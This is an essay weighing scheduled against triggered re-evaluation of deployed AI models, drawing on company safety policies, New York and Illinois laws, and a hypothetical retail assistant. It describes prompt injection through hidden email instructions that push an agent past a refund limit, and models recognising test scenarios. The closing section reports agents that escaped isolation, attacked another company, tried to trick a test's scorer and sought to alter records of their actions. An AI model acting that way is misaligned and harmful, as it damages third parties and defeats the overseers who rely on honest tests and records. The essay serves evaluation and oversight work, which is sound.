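# Should deployed AI models be re-evaluated on a schedule or when a signal triggers it?

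## What it means to re-evaluate a deployed model

A safety evaluation is a set of tests used to judge how much harm an AI model could do. Developers run most of these tests before they release a model. In the dataset behind *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which covers topics such as fairness and environmental impact, developers reported 87% of the results on their own models at release and 13% afterwards. Re-evaluation means testing a model for safety again after its release, or after a company has begun to use it internally. The two basic policies are to test again on fixed dates and to test again when something casts doubt on the old result.

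The best-known tests measure capabilities, meaning what a model can do when asked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among large AI developers, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model does on its own. In one demanding kind of test, novices attempt a simulated series of steps towards a weapon, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare how often each group succeeds. Other tests measure tendencies, meaning what a model does when nobody has asked for harm. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had models act as research assistants inside an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research.

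Evaluators also test safeguards, the protections around a model such as filters, monitors and access rules. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an example with invented figures, in which testers try 25 times to make a customer-service agent pay a refund above the permitted limit, and a check on the company's server blocks every attempt. Whether the check works well enough is still unresolved, because with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate reaches 13.7%, above the 10% maximum the testers had agreed beforehand to tolerate.

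Even a solid evaluation result describes only one system on one date. In Srivastava's scheme, a test result counts only for the set-up that the testers examined, under the conditions they used and for a limited time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when one of them no longer holds.

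Some developers build a time limit into their claims. Google DeepMind set alert thresholds for Gemini 2.5 Pro some margin below the dangerous level. If the model stays below those thresholds, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the company's argument that its model could not scheme against its overseers. The paper recommends asking how long such an argument holds and what would invalidate it, since the developer is working to add many of the capabilities that would undermine it.

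### What changes after release

Most deployed models do not learn from the people who use them. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the developer then freezes them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A chatbot that recalls a customer's name has looked it up in stored text, and its weights have not changed. With continual learning, a model would update its weights from live conversations, so it would move away from the model that evaluators tested even if nobody released an update. As of January 2026, according to the same piece, continual learning was still fairly distant for the leading models.

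A deployed model can need re-evaluation even if its weights are frozen, because people use it as part of a larger system. Suppose an online retailer builds a customer-service assistant on a model it rents from a provider. The assistant answers questions about orders, reads customer records and can refund small sums. The retailer tests it carefully in March and puts it into service because it keeps customers' data separate, stays within its refund limit and resists common attempts to manipulate it.

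In April the provider moves the model's name to a newer version. Many providers offer such names, called aliases, which point to whatever version they currently recommend. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers in their sample published a central list of which dated version each alias stood for, and none gave outsiders a way to check that the model on offer was the one in the safety report. The retailer has changed no code, but its assistant now follows instructions more faithfully. This is an improvement for legitimate instructions, but the assistant also follows instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in businesses, warns that a system that passes today may fail tomorrow because the provider has quietly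 updated the model.

Providers can also change a model's behaviour without replacing the model. They can store its weights at lower numerical precision to save money. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosting companies and found that only one disclosed the precision it used. Providers can also revise the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, or adjust the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. The same model can therefore behave differently depending on which company provides it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own interface lacks.

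A model's capabilities also depend on how much computation it uses. Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the operator decides how much computation they can use. A model that failed a dangerous task under a low limit may complete it under a higher one, even with the same weights.

Some changes come from the retailer, which in May lets the assistant read attachments and raises the refund limit because customers have complained about delays. Tools and permissions determine how much harm a mistake can do. A wrong call to the payment system moves money, so it is more serious than a wrong sentence in a chat. In Srivastava's invented example, 3 of 20 planted notes lead the agent to attempt a refund above its limit, and a test that checked only the agent's written replies could miss all three attempts.

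A deployed model's users can also change quickly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes a workshop participant who pointed out that the stakes differ according to whether the users are children, doctors or people caring for the elderly. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews. Between March and May 2026, the share of interviews for software and engineering jobs rose from 17% to 27%. Referrals supplied 79% of the applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% for those posted in August. Suppose our retailer starts to sell medicines in June, and its assistant begins to receive questions about doses that nobody thought to test in March. Attackers also change their methods, so a filter that stopped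 every known trick in March may not stop one published in August.

Tests become less useful over time. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, stop distinguishing between models once most models score near the top (saturation), and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers then write harder ones. Questions also leak into training data (contamination). *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for documenting tests in which test makers state in advance which events, such as saturation or contamination, would oblige them to reconsider a test. Models may also recognise a test. In the UK institute's study, two Claude models from late 2025 could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use when the researchers asked them to, so good behaviour in those scenarios is weaker evidence of how the models behave in real use.

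The judges can change while the model stays the same. Two reviewers of the interview agent scored the same batches of recordings and differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The raw scores flattened when the stricter reviewer joined the team, and a clear improvement appeared only after Zhang and Esposito corrected for the reviewers.

By September, the retailer's test report still accurately describes the assistant it had in March, but it is no longer a reliable guide to the one customers are using. Each step that led to this was reasonable.

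Zhang and Esposito tried to measure how quickly a test result goes out of date. Their method treats the agent's reliability as a hidden quantity that changes over time. Just after a test, the variance of the firm's estimate of that reliability is P₀. Each week adds q to account for changes that the firm's records don't explain, so the variance after s weeks is P₀ + qs. The old result is no longer useful once the variance reaches D², where D is the size of a change that the firm would care about. This takes (D² − P₀)/q weeks, or about five weeks when D is set to the largest shift they saw around any deliberate update. They call this figure imprecise because it rests on a few sudden changes, and it comes from a single agent. That agent's adjusted score also rose by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August, so the firm's test results were going out of date while the risk of a bad interview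 was, if anything, falling.

### Who tests, and how thoroughly

Either the developer or the deploying organisation might re-test a model, but they have different access to it. The developer, which trains and controls the model, can inspect its weights, test it without its safeguards, and test a new version before anyone else has it. The deploying organisation, such as the retailer, only uses the model in a product. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual levels of access: internal teams see everything, regulators and trusted outside auditors see part, and users and independent researchers can only send inputs and study outputs. The retailer has this last level of access to the provider's model. Its contract may restrict testing further, since six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample had terms that forbid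 benchmarking or that a provider could plausibly use against it.

Rao and colleagues note that the developer also does not know how people use its model unless it hears from the companies that deploy it. Only the retailer knows that the assistant can now read attachments, that it sells medicines, and what customers complained about last week. The developer has to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon, which the retailer could not do, while the retailer has to check whether the refund limit holds. Re-evaluating the model is therefore a different job for each of them, triggered by different events.

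Re-evaluations also differ in how much testing they involve. A light check is cheap and mostly automated. For example, the retailer might replay two hundred stored conversations every night and have a program compare the answers with approved ones. A full re-evaluation repeats the whole risk assessment, with expert testing and a fresh decision on whether the risk is acceptable. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated tests run quickly but often give an incomplete picture, while attacks by experts and studies with human participants take longer and provide better evidence about real harm. A light check that turns up something odd can lead to a full re-evaluation. The two should still run on different timetables, because a replay can run every night as routine engineering but an experiment with human novices cannot.

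### Ways of choosing the moment

Scheduled re-evaluation runs at fixed intervals, regardless of what has happened in between. Triggered re-evaluation starts after a defined event or measurement, such as a new model version, a serious incident, or a score below a set threshold. The trigger must be written down in advance and require someone to act, because otherwise the policy amounts to investigating problems only once they cause embarrassment.

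Continuous assessment has two meanings. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), it means constant, automatic checks of risks and controls. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) uses it for assessment by outside evaluators whom a developer hosts on an ongoing basis. Neither requires repeating every test every day. An unannounced assessment happens on a date that the evaluator picks and keeps secret from the organisation being tested, so the organisation cannot prepare for it.

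Organisations can combine scheduled and triggered re-evaluation. Under Srivastava's proposal, for example, someone reviews a piece of evidence when its validity period ends or a component it depends on changes, whichever comes first.

The field has not settled on an answer. In 2025, the US institute held workshops with more than 250 participants in total. One participant asked whether the factors that set the pace of monitoring are "event-driven or temporal – maybe both?", and Rao and colleagues list the question as open. Brundage and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how large a change should be before an auditor has to recertify a system.

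The case for re-evaluating on a schedule depends largely on whether risk grows simply because time has passed since the last test. Maintenance engineers plot this relation as a failure curve. A rising curve is a strong reason for fixed dates. If the curve is flat, fixed dates need another justification, such as catching failures that nobody has noticed. Triggers work only if a sign of trouble appears long enough before the harm to leave time to test and act. Engineers call this gap the P-F interval. Someone also has to decide which signals deserve a response, since a deployed system produces far more odd measurements than anyone could investigate. Re-tests and false alarms both take up the time of experts who could be doing other safety work. In many cases, the organisation that runs the policy would also suffer from a bad result, and it can avoid one by choosing an easy test for the scheduled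 date or setting trigger thresholds so high that they are never reached.

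## The case for a fixed schedule

Between March and September, the retailer made no decision that obviously called for a new test of the assistant. Even selling medicines looked like a matter for the shop rather than for the people who test its software. A rule to test every three months would have led to tests in June and September, whatever anyone thought of the changes. The main argument for fixed dates is that the retailer gets a test even if it fails to notice that it needs one.

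Without a fixed schedule, someone has to decide when a new review is needed, and the person best placed to decide may have a reason to wait. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that many events that would justify a new review are visible only inside the developer, so outside evaluators depend on the developer to report them. The two sides may then disagree about whether a change is big enough to matter. A developer that invites evaluators when it sees fit may be more willing to do so when it expects a good result. If the test dates are published, outsiders can tell that a test is overdue without inside information.

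Scheduled re-evaluations can also reveal problems nobody foresaw. People write triggers for problems they can imagine, whereas experts doing a full re-evaluation can look at the whole system again. They will find something new only if part of the test is open-ended. If the retailer replays the same two hundred conversations every quarter, it will never learn how the assistant answers questions about doses. Few AI companies have promised this kind of search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. Nine scored 10% or less for having a process to identify new kinds of risk after release.

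Regular tests produce results that people can compare over time. If the retailer tests its assistant only after a burst of complaints, every result will come from a bad week, and the company will have no figures from ordinary weeks for comparison. Testing at equal intervals avoids this bias, but the test has to stay the same, which is hard to arrange. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy. According to the October 2024 entry, the company had replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy because it thought the new tasks gave a stronger assessment. A better test is welcome, but its results can't be compared with earlier ones unless the company runs the old and new versions side by side at least once.

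A second test can also show whether the repairs made after the first one worked. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up. Agreeing on a date would have committed them to checking that the repairs worked and that later changes to the system had not undone them.

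Finally, a fixed schedule makes reviews easier to organize. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and they have other work. If they know the date of a review in advance, they can keep the time free, and the developer can arrange supervision, workspace and access to its systems. Both sides can reuse much of the paperwork and security set-up for the next review.

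### Two laws that rely on a yearly date

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an AI hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so it would show if a tool put forward 40% of the men who applied but only 20% of the women. The research institute Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as making employers account for how their systems behave towards actual job seekers.

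The one-year limit applies to the age of the audit, so a vendor could change its tool a month after an audit and an employer could keep relying on the old result for eleven more months. The five weeks that Zhang and Esposito estimated for their interview agent is about a tenth of the time New York allows, though they measured reliability rather than bias.

New York City's Local Law 144 remains in force, but the city has enforced it poorly. The city agency began enforcement in July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's work "ineffective" because it handled complaints badly and reviewed employers' compliance inaccurately, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32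 companies and found 17 potential violations where the agency had found one. The agency also did little to seek out violations itself, but has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the enforcement gaps among developments employers should know about.

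This experience weakens the claim that a fixed schedule requires no decisions. Even when the schedule determines when an employer's audit is due, someone still has to check that it took place. Complaints are a poor way to find missed audits, since a rejected applicant has little reason to look up an audit's date.

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to commission an independent audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, so no company has had to undergo an audit under it yet. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the Senate-passed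 text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

### An audit of procedures is a different thing from a test

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that third-party auditors must evaluate whether a company has substantially complied with the Act and assess its internal controls. Neither task requires them to test a model, although the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* gives the impression that they will examine the models themselves.

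The retailer could pass an audit of its procedures and fail a test of its assistant on the same day. An auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, kept the results, and gave a named person the authority to switch the assistant off. A tester would send the assistant an email with hidden instructions and see whether it paid out a refund.

Some companies have volunteered for similar audits. Stelling and colleagues found that G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to yearly external audits of whether it follows its own policy. Anthropic had committed to an outside review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

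An audit of procedures can still support a testing schedule. If a developer has promised in its published framework to test every six months and then skips a round, an Illinois auditor should report it, because the Act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. But the auditor would have no missed round to report if the developer had not promised an interval. The Senate's text lists ten things that a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, the use of outside evaluators and criteria for updating the framework itself, but not an interval for re-testing models. The Act sets a quicker pace for reporting. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A developer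 could meet this deadline without running any new tests, because it applies only to passing on assessments.

### How Anthropic's three months became six

Anthropic's safety policy is the best-documented case of an AI company setting an interval for evaluating its models, missing it and changing it. The first version, which took effect in September 2023, committed the company to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. Effective compute accounts for both the computation used in training and improvements in training methods, so a fourfold increase means that a model has improved as much as it would have with four times the computation. The three-month rule covered improvements that come without a large new training run, such as those from fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) or better tools.

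In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It said its teams had used the extra time to refine their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation" and clarified how it would count the time.

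Elicitation matters because an evaluator wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model, and poor prompts make the model look safer than it is. The same review found that some of Anthropic's evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models as a result, and it did not blame the deadline for these gaps. Still, the gaps suggest what a team might leave out when it is short of time. A weak test finished on time can do more harm than a good one finished three days late, because people will rely on its results until the next round.

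Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which used the longer interval, required a comprehensive assessment once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation methods had accumulated. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could also order one at any time. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate how much those improvements added.

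A stronger reason than convenience for a fixed schedule is that people outside the company may learn to get more out of a model even while its weights stay frozen, and the developer's records don't show when this happens. A developer that could measure the gain directly could set a threshold and test when the model reached it. Anthropic could not, so it used elapsed time instead. This reason will weaken if someone develops a good measure, which Anthropic's policy describes as an area of continuing research.

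Under version 2.2, the six months determined when a comprehensive assessment fell due, and Anthropic then aimed to finish it within about a month. At that pace, a team would spend a third of its year on full assessments with a three-month cycle, and a sixth with a six-month cycle. On the longer cycle, however, a dangerous improvement that appears just after one assessment could go unexamined for twice as long. Anthropic tried to allow for this by asking its testers to forecast how much better the model would do by the next round. It set a slower schedule for safeguards, with the stronger protections required for its more dangerous models needing re-approval at least once a year. It replaced these arrangements in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy around regular reports on the risks of all its deployed models.

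The episode is weak evidence that three months is too short. It concerns one late round of testing at one company, and the account comes from that company, which gained a looser rule. Anthropic might have kept the shorter interval by hiring more testers or allowing a few weeks' grace. The episode does support the narrower claim that when the interval is not much longer than the testing takes, a small delay puts a team in breach of its policy, and the team can avoid the breach by testing less carefully. The exact limit also made the lapse easy to identify. If the policy had said only that Anthropic would re-test after significant improvements, the company and its critics could have argued over whether it was late at all.

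A review can have a fixed starting date without a fixed end. In July and August 2026, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in which AI models had broken into another company's systems. They planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up open questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from following up unexpected findings, which a scheduled review is partly meant to produce.

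### What a rating of company policies rewarded

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covered three companies, found that their policies typically provided for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. But "after deployment" could mean a week later or three years later. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' frameworks, including on "evaluation frequency". For full marks, a company had to repeat its evaluations both at set times and as its training scaled up, and clearly explain why it chose that frequency.

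They wanted a stated pace for much the same reason as Anthropic. Tests need repeating because elicitation methods improve and models can be improved after their main training. Safeguards can also become inadequate while a model's capabilities stay the same. A second reason, which recurs throughout the rating, is that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments if those commitments are vague.

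The table shows these scores next to the same companies' scores for explaining how their elicitation would match a real attacker's efforts.

| Company | Evaluation frequency | Elicitation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 75% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 0% | 50% |
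| Amazon | 0% | 25% |
| Nvidia, xAI and Cohere | 0% | 0% |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised to do so at least every six months. Half of the companies scored zero for frequency. Naver gave no reason to think that its tests would be demanding. OpenAI described demanding tests but did not commit to a regular schedule. Users of either company's models would need to know both how often the models are tested and how demanding the tests are, since frequent tests are of little use if any model could pass them.

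The scores rate companies' published policies, and Stelling and colleagues stress that a company's practice may be better or worse than its policy. OpenAI may therefore have re-tested models despite scoring zero. Anthropic received full marks for a policy that it has since replaced.

### Two objections to fixed dates

Critics of fixed dates object that problems can arise between tests. The retailer's provider updated the model in April, and on a three-month schedule the next test would have come in June. For those two months the assistant would have been following instructions that strangers had hidden in emails. Defenders can answer that a schedule limits how long such a problem can go unnoticed, provided the test can detect it, and that without a schedule there is no limit. If problems arise at random times, they will go unnoticed for half an interval on average, which is about six weeks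 on a three-month schedule and three months on a six-month one.

This answer is reasonable for problems that cause harm slowly. It is much less convincing for a new attack that spreads online within a day, because no practical schedule of full re-evaluations would be fast enough. Even *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which sets out most of the advantages of periodic reviews, concedes that scheduled reviews may not happen when they are most needed.

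The other complaint is that scheduled tests waste experts' time. If nothing has changed since the last test, experts will spend weeks confirming what they already knew when they could have been examining a model that nobody has tested. The usual reply is that a company often believes nothing has changed because its own records show no change, as the retailer's records for April would have. A test that finds nothing new then gives the company evidence for what it had only assumed.

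Defenders can also propose starting each scheduled round with a light check and running a full re-evaluation only if the results look different. This saves a good deal of time but gives up part of the original case for a fixed schedule. Its designers choose in advance what the light check will measure, so it is likely to miss the same unforeseen problems that a trigger would.

Scheduled re-evaluation is wasteful in some cases. Suppose a firm sorts invoices with a fixed version of a model, runs it on its own computers, gives it no tools and has the same three clerks check every result. The firm would learn very little from a full re-evaluation every quarter, and even a yearly one would be hard to justify unless the risk can grow without any change the firm can see.

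## The case for re-evaluating only when something triggers it

The invoice firm is the easiest case for triggered re-evaluation, because nothing has changed since its last test. The retailer's March result went out of date because of particular changes, such as the provider's April update and the higher refund limit in May. Supporters of triggers argue that each change should have prompted a new test, because each undermined part of that result.

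Testers can also use a trigger to decide what to test. If the retailer tests its assistant because the refund limit has gone up, the testers know to attack the refund system and can postpone most of the privacy tests. If they test only because a scheduled date has arrived, they have to cover everything or guess what to focus on.

The argument for triggers is strongest when evaluators are scarce. Suppose a team is responsible for six systems and can carry out twelve full re-evaluations a year. If it re-evaluates each system twice a year and four of them have not changed, eight of the twelve re-evaluations go to systems whose old results still hold. The two systems that change every month get only four between them. A team that follows triggers could use all twelve on those two, provided it can tell which systems have changed.

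*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view among 22 experts at a workshop on how to build and maintain AI risk models. These models break a possible disaster into steps, such as a group attempting an attack, an AI system helping it and the defences failing, and assign a probability to each. The participants generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt an update, and that fixed dates alone should not. They did not agree on how often to update.

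Jackson and colleagues give four examples of suitable triggers: the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new result from a capability test, and the failure of one of the risk model's core assumptions. To notice a failed assumption, someone has to keep a list of what each estimate assumes, the evidence for it and how confident the experts were. They can then compare the list with incident reports, intelligence about attackers and records of how people use the AI system. Participants worried that both risk modelling and AI evaluation had too few resources to keep up.

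The workshop supports triggered testing only indirectly, because the participants were discussing when to revise estimates rather than when to test. Some of the evidence that would prompt a revision comes from tests, so developers would have less of it if they also waited for new evidence before testing. The participants objected to relying on a calendar alone, which does not rule out using fixed dates alongside triggers.

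*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, presents the companies' side of the argument. At the time, the EU was drafting a Code of Practice to help providers of general-purpose AI models comply with its AI Act. The draft expected some providers to report every six months on whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were adequate. The paper calls this "not risk-based" and warns that it would take engineers and researchers away from safety work to produce redundant documents. It proposes that providers update their reports on a model when a major shift in its risk makes this necessary.

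This objection concerns paperwork, so it is weak evidence against testing every six months. The draft already took some account of risk by placing this duty only on providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for models that could cause large-scale harm. The paper is right that a six-month deadline applies equally to a model that has changed a great deal and one that has barely changed. But it gives no estimate of how much work the reports would take, and its alternative would let the provider decide whether a shift was major enough to require a report.

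### When a new version needs a new assessment

Google DeepMind relies mainly on triggers to decide when to reassess later versions of a model. The current rule is in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17. The company still listed that version as the newest in late July, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, uses the same categories.

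The framework is built around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Before the company first releases a new frontier model, it normally assesses how close the model is to these levels. A later version needs another assessment if it has either meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company believes this could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

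To apply the rule, the company typically checks a version when it finishes a round of post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. Staff look at features such as the version's size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the critical levels. The results of this fairly routine check determine whether the company does the full assessment.

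Staff compare each new version with the last fully assessed one because small improvements add up. Suppose a developer releases ten updates and each raises a benchmark score by two points. No update looks important compared with the one before it, but the tenth version scores twenty points higher than the one the developer assessed.

Google DeepMind also reviews the framework itself at least once a year. It promises periodic assessments of any model that might be able to get around basic oversight and significantly undermine human control, but does not say how often.

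The rule for later versions does not cover a model that stays the same while outsiders learn to get more out of it. The company tries to allow for this in its original assessment by testing the model with the kinds of tools and computing power that people are likely to add. It also says it may update its risk assessments based on what it learns from monitoring a model after release.

A more common complaint about such rules is that nobody can say exactly what counts as a "material" change. The framework's glossary defines a material capability increase partly as a material increase in performance, which is circular. Its only example is a version that reaches a critical level the previous version had not. But the company would need a capability assessment to be confident of that, and the rule is meant to determine whether to do one. The lighter tests help, but they are optional.

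Outsiders would therefore find it hard to show that the company had broken its rule. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Before this version, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development. Outsiders may also see few of the results. In 2025, Fortune reported that Google planned to publish its fuller safety reports once per model family. One critic warned that the company might stop publishing separate results for versions tailored to tasks like coding, even though these can behave very differently from the original model.

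Supporters of triggers can reply that developers could use numerical thresholds instead, as Anthropic's old policy and Naver's did. Such thresholds are much easier to check if the developer publishes its measurements, but they cover only what the developer measures. When the retailer let its assistant read attachments, the model's benchmark scores stayed the same. The retailer would need a separate list of changes that always require a test, such as a new tool or a higher refund limit.

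Another answer is to accept that someone has to use judgment but limit where they use it. A developer could run a light check on every new version and use its discretion only to decide whether the results justify a full re-evaluation. It could also publish its reasons whenever it decides against one. Google DeepMind's policy is close to this, but it does not require a light check on every version or promise to publish the reasons.

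### A review that began with an incident

OpenAI's investigation in the summer of 2026 is a well-documented example of a triggered review. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack when they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates. The main part of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, and on July 20 the company found evidence that its own models were responsible. It said so publicly on July 21.

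Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then announced that METR would assess how the models had behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research started work on the assessment at OpenAI's offices on July 29, three weeks after the attack began. They made three visits totalling six days and published METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26.

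The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the review period, June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the records the investigators examined dated from July 7 or later.

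For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader one for the third visit. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the models had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

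The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They also could not search OpenAI's internal systems and had to ask the company for data. The transcripts were far too long to read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents made errors that nobody noticed for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had given a misleading account.

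OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report acknowledges. METR also says that, while drafting and editing, it knew its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected some of its judgment calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each a separate copy of a model working on its own task, had been communicating even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic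 scorer worked so that they could trick it, although many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Some agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions.

The test had also contributed. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the required method, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

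A routine evaluation would probably not have covered most of this. The incident gave the investigators specific questions and a large body of real-world evidence, which no simulated test could have provided.

But the investigation was much narrower than a full re-evaluation. The agreed terms excluded whether the models had behaved like this elsewhere, whether they might do something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. Anyone deciding whether it was safe to keep using these models would want answers to most of these questions. A company that promises a review after every serious incident should therefore say in advance what the review will cover. Otherwise, it could keep its promise with a very limited inquiry.

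It could also settle the practical terms in advance. OpenAI reached its agreement with the investigators eight days after publicly accepting responsibility. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that investigators could respond faster if they already had an agreement on access and knew the developer's systems.

### Triggers that come too late

The OpenAI investigation also shows the most serious objection to triggers, which is that they can come too late. The investigation could begin only after the models had attacked another company, and OpenAI then took at least a week to realise its own models were responsible. That delay would be far more dangerous if a model were attacking a hospital or helping someone build a weapon.

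Supporters can answer that many triggers come before any harm. A developer can test a new version before releasing it, and the retailer can test its assistant before raising the refund limit. Incidents often have warning signs too. According to Forlini, OpenAI acknowledged that with hindsight "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised ways to communicate since at least May. OpenAI also said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, twelve days before the main attack began. If OpenAI had noticed this at the time, and had required an immediate review of any unauthorised administrator access, the review could have started before the attack.

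Re-evaluating only when something triggers it depends on someone noticing the trigger, which is hard. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Important warning signs are also much easier to pick out after an incident than to choose beforehand from everything that thousands of agents do.

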